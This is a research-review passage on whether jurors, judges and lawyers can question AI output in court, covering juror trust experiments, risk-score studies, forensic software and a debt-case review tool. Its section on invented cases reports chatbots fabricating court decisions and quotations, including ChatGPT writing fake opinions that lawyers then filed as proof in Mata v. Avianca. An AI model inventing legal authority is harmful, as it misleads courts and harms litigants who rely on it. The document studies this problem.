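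Jurors also arrive with opinions about AI that they formed elsewhere. In the jail-term experiment, people's trust in earlier rounds predicted both their trust and their reliance in later ones. The experiment is part of Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which also covers a two-week delivery-planning task and interviews with logistics staff. The thesis found that first experiences can anchor people's behaviour and lead to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. Jurors who have had good results from a chatbot at home, with recipes or homework for example, may therefore expect the court's AI to be good at criminal law.

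A bad first impression can be just as misleading. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, note that people tend to react too strongly to occasional errors by an AI that performs well overall. People who use the AI over many cases have time to regain trust in it, but a juror who spots one mistake on the second day might ignore it for the rest of the trial.

### Jurors and AI evidence since 2025

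None of these experiments used a current AI system. Participants in Japan read a one-sentence description of the AI, Aydin and Malle changed a label, and Kahr and colleagues simulated their AI. The Florida tool was real, but it was a simple formula based on defendants from 2013 and 2014. Because the experiments studied people's reactions, they haven't gone out of date the way a test of an old chatbot has, but those reactions may have changed as more people have used AI.

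Newer studies of jurors are scarce and mostly about AI as part of the evidence. In *Hypothetical Courtroom*, participants read about the trial of a defendant with psychopathic traits, including testimony from an expert witness. Their confidence in the expert fell significantly after they learned that the expert had used AI. The testimony hadn't changed, so this resembles the Czech lawyers' lower ratings for a document with an AI label. But learning anything awkward about a witness late in the story might lower confidence, and the study doesn't separate that effect from a reaction to AI.

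In *Report on Findings from a Comparison of AI-Assisted and Conventional Jury Trials*, Gikay and Guilfoyne used mock trials to evaluate a voice-controlled system meant to speed up trials by finding and presenting documents, audio and video. The lawyers already know the evidence it retrieves, so they would probably notice if it displayed the wrong document. Jurors wouldn't rely on it for an opinion about the case.

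Specialists fear that jurors will trust AI evidence too much. Thomson Reuters quotes Jawwaad Johnson, who says people often treat AI output as factual, which inflates its credibility. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's 2025 summary of an American webinar on the subject raises the opposite concern, that jurors who have heard about faked recordings will start to doubt genuine ones.

Neither fear has much direct support from the experiments on advice. People didn't defer to an AI more than to a judge, and an argument didn't persuade them more when it came from an AI. If anything, the drop in confidence in the expert witness suggests suspicion. But a recommendation or a paragraph of argument is very different from a realistic video of the defendant at the scene, so courts can't infer from these experiments how jurors would react to such a video.

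### How jurors test technical evidence

P191 doubted that jurors could question an AI's answer, and courts have had the same worry about scientific evidence for more than a century. Courts call expert witnesses because jurors lack the relevant knowledge, but those jurors must then decide which expert is right. In *Juries Judging Science*, Hans (2025) reviews the research on how well this works and is fairly optimistic.

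Some of the best evidence comes from Arizona, where jurors may submit questions for witnesses. Diamond and colleagues studied 50 civil trials in which jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% of the questions were about credentials or experience, fewer than one would expect if jurors were simply deferring to whichever expert seemed more impressive. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. The jurors knew how to question an expert despite having no training in the subject.

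Trial judges also tend to agree with juries. In a classic 1960s study, judges said they would have reached the same verdict in 78% of criminal trials. Agreement is about as common in complex trials as in simple ones, which is hard to explain if jurors can't follow technical evidence. Agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, because judges can misunderstand the science too. Hans cites a finding that only about 7% of American federal judges majored in science or technology. Judges know more law than jurors, but that may give them only a small advantage when the question is how a piece of software works.

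Lempert examined 13 complex trials and judged 11 of the verdicts to be highly or moderately defensible. The other two verdicts were weaker because of what the jurors were told or not told. In one trial, several workers had asbestosis, a lung disease, to different degrees. The plaintiffs' expert said that the disease gets worse over time, and the defence called no witness to explain that its course varies. The jury therefore compensated all the workers as if they would become as ill as the worst case. In the other trial, the judge gave a confusing answer to a question about the verdict form.

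The asbestos jury made a sensible decision from incomplete evidence, and nothing in the testimony showed what was missing. The same problem arises when a research assistant leaves out a controlling case. Jurors can ask about the evidence they hear, but they usually depend on the lawyers to tell them what was left out.

### Opposing experts and cross-examination

Opposing experts have had mixed results as a check on expert testimony. Levett and Kovera gave mock jurors either good or bad scientific testimony from a defence expert, and some jurors also heard from an opposing expert. The opposing expert made them more sceptical even when the original testimony was good, which reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. In another experiment, cross-examination didn't help students notice flaws in an expert's research.

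Specific criticism seems to work better than general criticism. Mitchell and Garrett found that a defence expert could cancel out the effect of the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. An expert who talked about methods and error rates in general was less effective. But general criticism can sometimes work. In a later study of firearms evidence, an expert who described research on the technique's limits reduced the impact of the prosecution's examiner.

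This is discouraging for probabilistic systems, because the error rate is often the most important fact about such a system and jurors may not give it enough weight. A lawyer might do better to find one thing the system got wrong in the case being tried.

Jurors also struggle with probabilities. Hans describes a common mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose a DNA profile from a crime scene would match 1% of the population, and the defendant matches. Many people conclude that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty. But if 10,000 people could have left the sample, about 100 of them would match by chance, in addition to the person who left it. With no other evidence, the probability that the sample came from the defendant is about 1%. The opposite mistake is to ignore the match because other people would match too, even though the match narrows 10,000 people down to about 101.

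A face-recognition match or a risk score can lead to the same errors. Wording also matters, because people find a probability of 0.001 more impressive than a chance of 1 in 1,000. Hans suggests tables and other visual displays to prevent such mistakes. Lawyers who dislike numbers could make the same mistakes as jurors.

### What deliberation adds

Jurors can pool what they know. In an experiment by Hans and others, mock jurors watched a one-hour trial with conflicting testimony about mitochondrial DNA, which can link a hair to a suspect, but less precisely than ordinary DNA. The researchers tested the jurors' understanding before and after deliberation. Jurors with less formal education understood less at first and gained the most from the discussion. Jurors who had a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist to guide their decision, did better. In the Arizona trials,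 the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

Deliberation could greatly improve the chance of catching an AI's error. The juror in the earlier cost example caught only 20% of errors. If 12 such jurors checked the same output, and their chances of noticing an error were independent, at least one would notice it 93% of the time. The jury would benefit only if that juror could convince the rest, and 12 people would also raise more false alarms than one.

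In practice the improvement would be smaller, because jurors often miss the same errors. A fabricated case cited in the correct format would fool nearly every juror. Deliberation works best when a juror knows something relevant. A nurse, for example, might notice that an AI summary has confused two drugs. Jurors may also check less carefully because they expect one of the other 11 to do it.

Watamura and colleagues' participants, like those in the other advice experiments, decided alone. A real jury might therefore handle an AI's advice better than these participants did, or worse if one confident juror persuaded the others to accept whatever the AI recommended.

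### An expert witness and his prompt

In a trial, lawyers question technical evidence on the jury's behalf. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* described a Texas lawsuit brought by victims of an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory. An expert witness for 3M had used ChatGPT to help write his report. The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the text. One of his prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding."

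A juror who had only the finished report could have judged whether its reasoning seemed sound, but probably couldn't have told that somebody had asked for the conclusion in advance. The plaintiffs' lawyers had a strong reason to look for such a prompt, and they found it. Once they had, nobody needed to know engineering or how a language model works to see that requesting a particular conclusion is a poor way to find out who was at fault.

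The prompt doesn't prove that the report was wrong, and the jury would need other evidence to decide whether it was. The expert could have asked ChatGPT for a one-sided answer, received true facts and checked them all. There's also a risk that jurors would think less of an expert for using AI at all, as the participants in *Hypothetical Courtroom* seem to have done, even if the expert had asked a neutral question and verified the answer.

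This kind of check also depends on the opponent. The victims' lawyers had a multimillion-dollar case and a strong incentive to read the expert's prompts. An overworked defense lawyer might not scrutinize an expert as closely, and lawyers often find it hard to examine forensic software even when they try. If the experts on both sides had relied heavily on ChatGPT, neither side would have had much reason to bring it up.

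None of these safeguards apply when a juror privately consults a chatbot in the jury room, which courts generally forbid. The temptation is probably growing, because half of Americans had used an AI chatbot by 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026). A juror could ask a question as loaded as the 3M expert's without realising it. The other jurors might hear and debate the answer without seeing the question, and the lawyers wouldn't know there was anything to cross-examine.

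## Do judges and lawyers check what AI gives them?

Some lawyers and judges don't check what AI gives them. American courts have identified hundreds of filings in which lawyers relied on material that an AI had invented, and a few judges have put such material in their own decisions. But nobody knows how many lawyers do check, because a fabricated citation that a lawyer deletes before filing leaves no public record. Judges can't look up whether a risk score is right, because it is a forecast. They don't seem to follow these scores blindly, but there is little evidence that the scores they reject are the inaccurate ones.

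### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline, and their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers would have discovered the problem if they had looked up the cases before filing the brief or after the citations were questioned.

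This account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It covers decisions worldwide where a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes an exception for some judicial decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November.

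Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, used the database to show who was responsible in the American cases:

| American cases | People without a lawyer | Lawyers | Judges | Expert witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 308 | 208 | 4 | 4 |
| 2026, to 27 July | 405 | 256 | 4 | 2 |

By 12 October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, had counted 1,492 American cases since the list began. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people without a lawyer and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The lawyers' share is smaller in Australia. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* describes a separate database of 295 Australian cases of problematic AI use, 81% of them by people representing themselves.

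The American split partly supports P191, the survey respondent who trusted lawyers to fact-check. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that people without a lawyer brought about 17% of federal civil suits after generative AI became widespread, up from about 11% before. If they account for 59% of the hallucination cases, they get caught far more often per lawsuit than lawyers do. The comparison is rough because the database also covers state courts, where the share of people without a lawyer may differ. It also can't show whether people without a lawyer get caught more because they check less or because they use AI more.

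Most known cases of AI-tainted filings by lawyers come from small firms. In *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were lawyers working alone. Lawyers who work alone may have nobody to check their work, but Pfefferkorn also says small practices dominate the American profession, so they would account for a large share of the cases even if every firm were equally careless. Two of the firms had more than 1,000 lawyers, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions hallucinations in filings by prominent firms as recently as April 2026.

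Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion. Gultekin-Várkonyi reports that it contained fabricated quotes, misdescribed rulings, statements falsely attributed to the defendants and a reference to a case that apparently never existed. The opponent or the judge may catch an invented case in a lawyer's brief, but a judge's opinion takes effect without anyone else's approval, and other courts may cite it.

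### Why some lawyers didn't check

*Who Checks the Citations?* notes that lawyers who have to explain a fabricated citation to a court often say they were short of time. That is plausible, but some lawyers kept filing unchecked citations after they knew about the problem. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which a lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations, many filed after he had been alerted. He told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. In the earlier cost example, a lawyer whose tool was wrong 10% of the time had good reason to check everything, provided that the lawyer bore the loss from an error.

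A rule requiring lawyers to check may not be enough either. Williams cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed documents with hallucinations anyway.

Lawyers still need to check the output of professional products, though buying one may make them feel safer. Of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample where the court record named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT. AI tools from the two big legal research companies also appeared, with Westlaw's in six cases and Lexis's in three. In a federal appeal decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vaquill quotes the court's warning that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers". Most records don't name the tool, so these numbers don't show which products are safest.

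When people don't check the AI output they file, someone else has to. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge named Wilson says that people without a lawyer used to file one or two motions and can now file ten in 20 minutes. One document, which she believes a chatbot wrote, cited real law and described it accurately, but none of it was relevant to the case. A citation checker would have found nothing wrong, but the judge still had to read the document and explain why it didn't help.

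### What the count can't show

The table uses made-up numbers to compare a profession that checks most of its AI-assisted drafts with one that checks none. Suppose that 5% of drafts contain an invented case before any checking, and that courts notice one in five of the faulty drafts that reach them and write about it.

| | Most lawyers check | No lawyers check |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted drafts | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
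| Drafts with an invented case | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Caught before filing | 45,000 | 0 |
| Filed with an invented case | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Recorded in a court decision | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A legal profession that catches 90% of its AI errors and one that catches none could both produce 1,000 recorded cases, if the first made ten times as many errors. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how many filings involved AI and how many errors lawyers removed before filing. They don't know either number, or how many fabricated citations went unnoticed.

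*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000, or 0.002%. Clio points out that the count includes only the errors somebody caught. The rate also does not show how often people who use AI fail to check its output, because the 40 million include a vast number of lawsuits in which nobody used AI.

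KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the 2026 civil suits they studied in two California counties, excluding debt collection. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Both figures depend on recognising AI writing, which is unreliable, and they would miss a lawyer who used AI only for research. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) mentions a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work. If use is anywhere near that common, most lawyers who use AI have never appeared in the database, either because they check its output or because nobody has caught them.

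Charlotin himself doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. He told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". The number may also be falling. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. The last figure covers little more than half a quarter, and courts can take months to rule on a filing, so the recent totals will probably rise. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, so even a real decline wouldn't show that lawyers have become more careful.

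The errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that said in February that the problem now often involves false quotes or false statements of law. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresented real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. The true share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, because a judge can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real one to see that it was misrepresented.

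### How often research tools are wrong

The most widely cited error rates are old. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) traces the 17% to 33% error rate for commercial research tools to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues. According to Pfefferkorn, Magesh's team tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, along with GPT-4, a model from 2023. For general-purpose models, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% on questions about federal court cases. These results explain why courts became alarmed, but they are too old to show how far to trust a product today.

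Lawyers have few newer figures to use. In 2026, Williams still gave 17% to 33% as the failure rate for commercial tools. Williams adds that existing studies count how often a tool fails but don't measure how serious the failures are or how easily a reader would notice them. A lawyer needs all three to decide what to check. A tool that often gets page numbers wrong may be less dangerous than one that occasionally reports the opposite of what a court decided.

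The evidence on invented citations is better. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study, tested eight versions of ChatGPT, each the default for free users at some point, on 92 legal drafting tasks. The researchers looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or the name and reference didn't match. The hallucination rate was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

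Those percentages are per citation, and a single brief may have dozens. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations from GPT-5.1 would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one invented or mismatched case:

1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁰ ≈ 0.49

With the best GPT-4o, the chance that a document contains at least one error would be about 12%. In practice, errors probably cluster in documents about obscure points of law, so fewer documents would contain errors, but those documents would contain more of them. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

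GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and there are signs that later models invent less. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a report in Nature about a test of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest almost never cited academic sources that didn't exist. Legal citations may differ, but a similar improvement would fit the decline in Charlotin's numbers. The remaining errors would then mostly be real cases that don't support the claim. These are harder for lawyers to catch because checking them takes the most legal knowledge and the most time, which gives a hurried lawyer more reason to skip the check.

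Lawyers can also use AI to check citations. In the Princeton test, a system built on GPT-5 with access to legal databases caught 84.4% of the errors that the researchers had planted in excerpts from briefs. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55%. This implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer would still have to look up everything it flagged, and a lawyer who looked up nothing else would miss about one error in six.

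### What judges do with risk scores

Since a judge can't fact-check a risk score in a single case, the useful questions are how much the score changes judges' decisions and whether it improves them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research on criminal risk scores, most of it American and published between 2010 and 2025, and found that the scores predict offending better than chance. Researchers measure this with the AUC, which is the chance that a random defendant who went on to offend had a higher score than a random one who didn't. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. One review of six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment, found values from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the tools ranked roughly three pairs in ten the wrong way round.

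The best evidence on how judges respond is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the first of its kind in real courts. It covered 1,891 cases, and judges saw the assessment in only some of them. When they saw it, their decisions matched its recommendation 70% of the time. But seeing it did not significantly change how often they were too lenient with people who would offend again or too strict with people who wouldn't. This was true for men and women and across racial groups.

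Judges may defer little to an assessment even if their decisions match its recommendations 70% of the time, because an agreement rate can't show whether the assessment changed their decisions. Suppose the assessment recommends lenient conditions for 80% of defendants, and a judge who never sees it also chooses lenient conditions for 80%. If the decisions and recommendations were unrelated, they would still agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). They would agree more often if both were based partly on the defendant's criminal record.

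The trial could also have missed a small effect. The main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of cases, so if half the cases were in each group, a difference of up to about four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reasonably conclude that the score is far from transforming criminal justice, but a court that handles 50,000 defendants a year might care about a two-point change.

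Other studies found slightly larger effects but are less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 analysis that combined 22 studies of courts that had adopted risk tools. The odds of incarceration fell by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15%. If half of the defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, a 37% drop in the odds would reduce that share to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts that adopt a risk tool often want to jail fewer people anyway.

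### When judges overrule the score

Several studies found that judges often overrule risk scores. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that judges will let a machine decide, but it isn't evidence that they catch its mistakes. Suppose a score gives yes-or-no advice on 100 defendants and is right about 70 of them. Two of the judges below reject the advice 30 times:

| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
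|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who follows all of it | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Judge who rejects 30 at random | 21 | 9 | 58 |
| Judge who rejects mostly wrong advice | 10 | 20 | 80 |

Overruling scores improves a judge's decisions only if more than half of the overruled scores were wrong. Knowing that a judge overruled 30 scores is therefore not enough to tell whether the judge did better or worse than the scores alone.

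Judges could plausibly do better than the algorithm because they know things its score leaves out, such as details of the offence or how the defendant behaves in court, but only some of this information is useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. These judges were much less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which isn't a good predictor of misconduct. The difference came from which extra facts the judges acted on, not from legal training, which they all had.

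Another study in the review, by Kleinberg and colleagues, suggests how much good advice could help judges. In their data, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct (mostly missing court) almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious. In simulations, following an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. But the simulations assumed that judges would follow the algorithm, and they used a modern machine-learning model, while most courts use much simpler formulas.

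The most evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia, where a risk tool recommends alternatives to prison, such as probation, for low-risk offenders. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. The recommendation made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

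About 14% of offenders reoffended when judges followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 25.71% when judges jailed them instead. Yi-Jen Ho, who led the study, concludes that following the tool reduces both incarceration and reoffending. That may be right, because people who are jailed can lose their jobs and homes, which can make another offence more likely. But the judges chose whom to jail, and if they correctly recognised the riskier people among those the tool had rated low-risk, the jailed group would have reoffended more whatever the sentence. The higher rate would then reflect the judges' skill at spotting the tool's mistakes. These figures can't settle which explanation is right. Researchers would need to compare similar offenders who happened to come before stricter or more lenient judges.

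The racial pattern suggests that at least some of the overruling was unjustified. Judges declined the tool's recommended alternatives to jail more often for Black offenders, who were 6% less likely than similar White offenders to get an alternative and received jail terms that averaged a month longer. In another Virginia study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from the advice partly according to age, marital status, employment and race. Judges were harsher than advised with Black defendants, while the other characteristics were associated with more lenient sentences. Leniency towards a young or employed offender can be a deliberate choice about what someone deserves, which a risk score doesn't measure, but the difference by race is much harder to defend.

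Judges who reject advice for bad reasons are under-relying on it, but courts may find this harder to notice than over-reliance. A judge who follows a score and releases someone who then commits a violent crime may end up in the news, but when a judge overrules a score and jails someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have caused trouble.

### Defence lawyers and forensic software

Even lawyers who want to check a probabilistic system may be unable to. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States about software that police and prosecutors use to produce evidence. Most were public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. Examples of the software include facial recognition and probabilistic genotyping, which estimates how much more likely a mixed DNA sample would be if the defendant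 had contributed to it than if somebody else had.

Some defenders didn't know that software was involved. Police might use it to search for a face, show the resulting photo to a witness and tell the defence only that a witness had identified the suspect. Because the prosecution doesn't present the search as evidence, the defence usually has no right to a hearing on whether it was reliable. DNA reports sometimes didn't name the software, so a lawyer had to recognise it from the wording of the statistics.

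When defenders did know, companies often refused to show them the program because it was a trade secret. Under one company's confidentiality agreement, an expert who found a fault might have needed the company's permission to tell the court. One participant asked for a company's bug records and learned that it had never kept any. Another participant had seen no tests of a gunshot detector in big cities, where tall buildings and traffic might confuse it.

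Laboratories typically ran the DNA software only on the prosecution's theory. A defender might want to test another theory, such as that the defendant's brother contributed to the sample. The lab could run that test, but several participants thought their labs sided with prosecutors, and one said that labs often told the prosecution about such requests. A request could therefore reveal the defence strategy.

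The defenders also lacked the expertise to find faults in the software. Their training was in law, so they relied on expert witnesses, who were scarce. Many people who understood these systems worked for the companies or the government. The independent experts were overworked, and in at least one place the court didn't pay them until the case was over. A participant whose office had its own experts called the difference "night and day", but most offices can't afford them.

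Public defenders were also short of time. Jin and Salehi cite a national study in which almost 75% of county-based public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload. In New Orleans, some defenders once had about seven minutes per client. The research attorneys in Los Angeles who had four minutes for a default judgment were similarly rushed, but a wrong answer there cost somebody money, whereas a public defender's client may go to prison.

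When defenders got close to a serious challenge, the prosecution sometimes withdrew the evidence or offered a better plea deal. Defenders usually welcomed this because they had to put their client first. But then no court examined the software, and the next defendant's lawyer had to start again.

Participants felt that judges and jurors believed the software too readily. They described people who saw machines as objective, and jurors who had learned from television that DNA settles everything. They thought judges often approved the new DNA software because they trusted traditional DNA tests, which are much better established, and that some judges deferred to the police and prosecutors who used it. Very large numbers made the problem worse. When software reports that the evidence is 800 octillion times more likely under the prosecution's theory, people treat the result as certain, even though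 it depends on which theories the lab compared.

These are the impressions of defenders, whose job is to attack the evidence, and Jin and Salehi didn't interview judges or jurors. Defenders may well be more likely to remember juries that ignored them than juries that listened. In the experiments on AI advice, laypeople didn't defer to an AI more than to a human. But those experiments differ from a trial, where a laboratory and a prosecutor stand behind a DNA result, and jurors may be trusting them as much as the software.

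### Do professionals suffer from automation bias?

Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that generative AI's fluent, human-like text encourages lawyers and judges to accept it without the checking it needs, so hallucinations pass into legal documents. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the fear of automation bias is exaggerated. They found no sign that judges use risk scores as a shortcut. In Virginia, the risk-scoring tool's influence shrank over time, whereas complacency should have made it grow.

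The randomised trial is stronger evidence than the 70% agreement rate that judges don't simply defer to the assessment. An analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the assessment's recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judges' own and imposed cash bail too often. If judges had deferred to it heavily, they should have become too strict more often, but they didn't. The average could hide a few judges who followed bad advice and others who reacted against it, but widespread deference would probably have shown up.

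There are many hallucination cases, but they are weaker evidence of automation bias than they might seem, because they come from a list that includes only lawyers who failed to catch the errors. Some of these lawyers might also have signed a junior colleague's draft without reading it, in which case the problem is carelessness about any draft. Still, the lawyers in *Mata* defended invented cases after two warnings and went back to ChatGPT for proof, which is hard to explain without some misplaced trust in ChatGPT.

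Both sides may be right about the output they studied, because rejecting a score takes a judge less effort than rejecting a draft takes a lawyer. The judge has to consider the case anyway and will often have an opinion before looking at the score, so setting it aside takes no research. A lawyer who asks for a draft may not yet have an opinion about which cases apply, and rejecting the draft means doing the work that the tool was supposed to save. This difference in effort could explain why professionals ignore a score that might help them but file a brief that they should have checked.

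If so, how judges have treated risk scores is a poor guide to how they will treat newer tools. A judge given three pages of well-written reasoning about the defendant, instead of a couple of numbers, may find it harder to disagree and would need much longer to check the reasoning.

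## What makes a system's output easier to question, for experts and for laypeople?

An AI's answer is easiest to question when it comes with evidence people can check it against, such as the line in a court filing where a date appears. Law students who used a tool built this way reviewed debt cases faster and made about 45% fewer mistakes than students without it. Explanations of how a system reached its answer are less useful, because they can make people trust a decision more without helping them see whether it is right. Nobody seems to have tested linked evidence with laypeople doing legal work, though it has helped laypeople check facts on other subjects.

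### Evidence and explanations

The Default Assistant, the tool that Worledge and colleagues built for the Los Angeles court, might give 4 December 2022 as the date of a debtor's last payment. Beside the date, it displays a linked quotation from page 2 of the company's complaint. The AI didn't write the quotation, so it is evidence the reader can check the date against. If the date in the complaint is different, the reader will see the mistake in seconds.

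Worledge and colleagues cite research by Turpin and others showing that a language model's explanations of why it gave an answer don't always match how it produced that answer. Fok and Weld argued that even accurate explanations help only if they let the reader verify the answer. Follow-up questions can make answers somewhat easier to verify. *JudgmentLens* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about a long court judgment from the text of the case. If a reply points to a passage, the reader can check the reply against it.

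| What the system shows | What a reader can find out | What the reader still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the source passage | Whether the source exists and contains the words | Relevant sources that the system left out |
| Reasons for the answer | Whether the argument is consistent | Whether its facts are true |
| A confidence score or error rate | How much checking is worthwhile | Whether this particular answer is wrong |
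| An argument for the other side | Weak points and omissions that the opponent mentions | Anything that both sides miss or avoid |

Links make it much easier to check whether a source exists, but a reader may still need legal training to judge whether it supports the claim.

### Debt cases with the Default Assistant

Worledge and colleagues tested the tool on 66 law students. The students received 80 minutes of training, designed with a research attorney from the court, and then had ten minutes for each case. All of them worked through the same checklist of legal requirements with the same files, but one of the two groups also saw the AI's recommendation on each requirement, with an explanation and quotations from the file.

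| Correct decisions | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Time saved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Who bought the debt from whom | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
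| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |
| **Average** | **88.4%** | **92.7%** | **93.7%** | **25.9%** |

The students with the tool scored on average 5.3 percentage points (6.0%) higher than the other group. They also saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, or about a minute and a half per case. The gains in accuracy were statistically significant for the first three requirements in the table, and the time savings were significant for all requirements except the purchase history and the proof of agreement.

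A student who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would have scored 92.7%. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from the AI's accuracy, and only about one point from the students' own checking. The trial also had no group that saw recommendations without quotations, so it can't show how much the quotations contributed. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and others in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

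However, Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the AI's mistakes, so over-reliance was below 50%. The comparison covers 1,428 decisions (204 case reviews with seven requirements each), and the AI was wrong in roughly 104 of them. The students made about 90 mistakes in total, and at least 39 of those must have come from rejecting a correct recommendation, so under-reliance was between 3% and 7%.

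Worledge and colleagues measure over-reliance more narrowly, counting a wrong recommendation only if a student with the tool accepted it and a student without the tool got that requirement right. This happened in a few cases for each requirement. They measure appropriate reliance by counting correct recommendations that students accepted where the unassisted students had gone wrong. Appropriate reliance outweighed over-reliance.

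The tool reduced false alarms more than missed defects. The published rates imply that students without the tool wrongly rejected a requirement about 145 times, compared with 77 times for students with it. Students without the tool missed about 22 of 89 defects, and students with it missed 14. Six of the eight additional defects they caught involved the same requirement, that the company ask for no more money than its complaint allowed.

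This matters because the Los Angeles court tends to make the opposite mistake. It rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. The trial is good evidence that the tool saves time, but weaker evidence that it would protect debtors from judgments the court shouldn't grant.

### How much of the task needed legal training?

The checklist already contained much of the law, because court staff and legal academics had worked out which facts the statute requires. A student checking the time limit therefore mainly had to find two dates and see whether they were more than four years apart. Someone without legal training could probably do that with the right page open.

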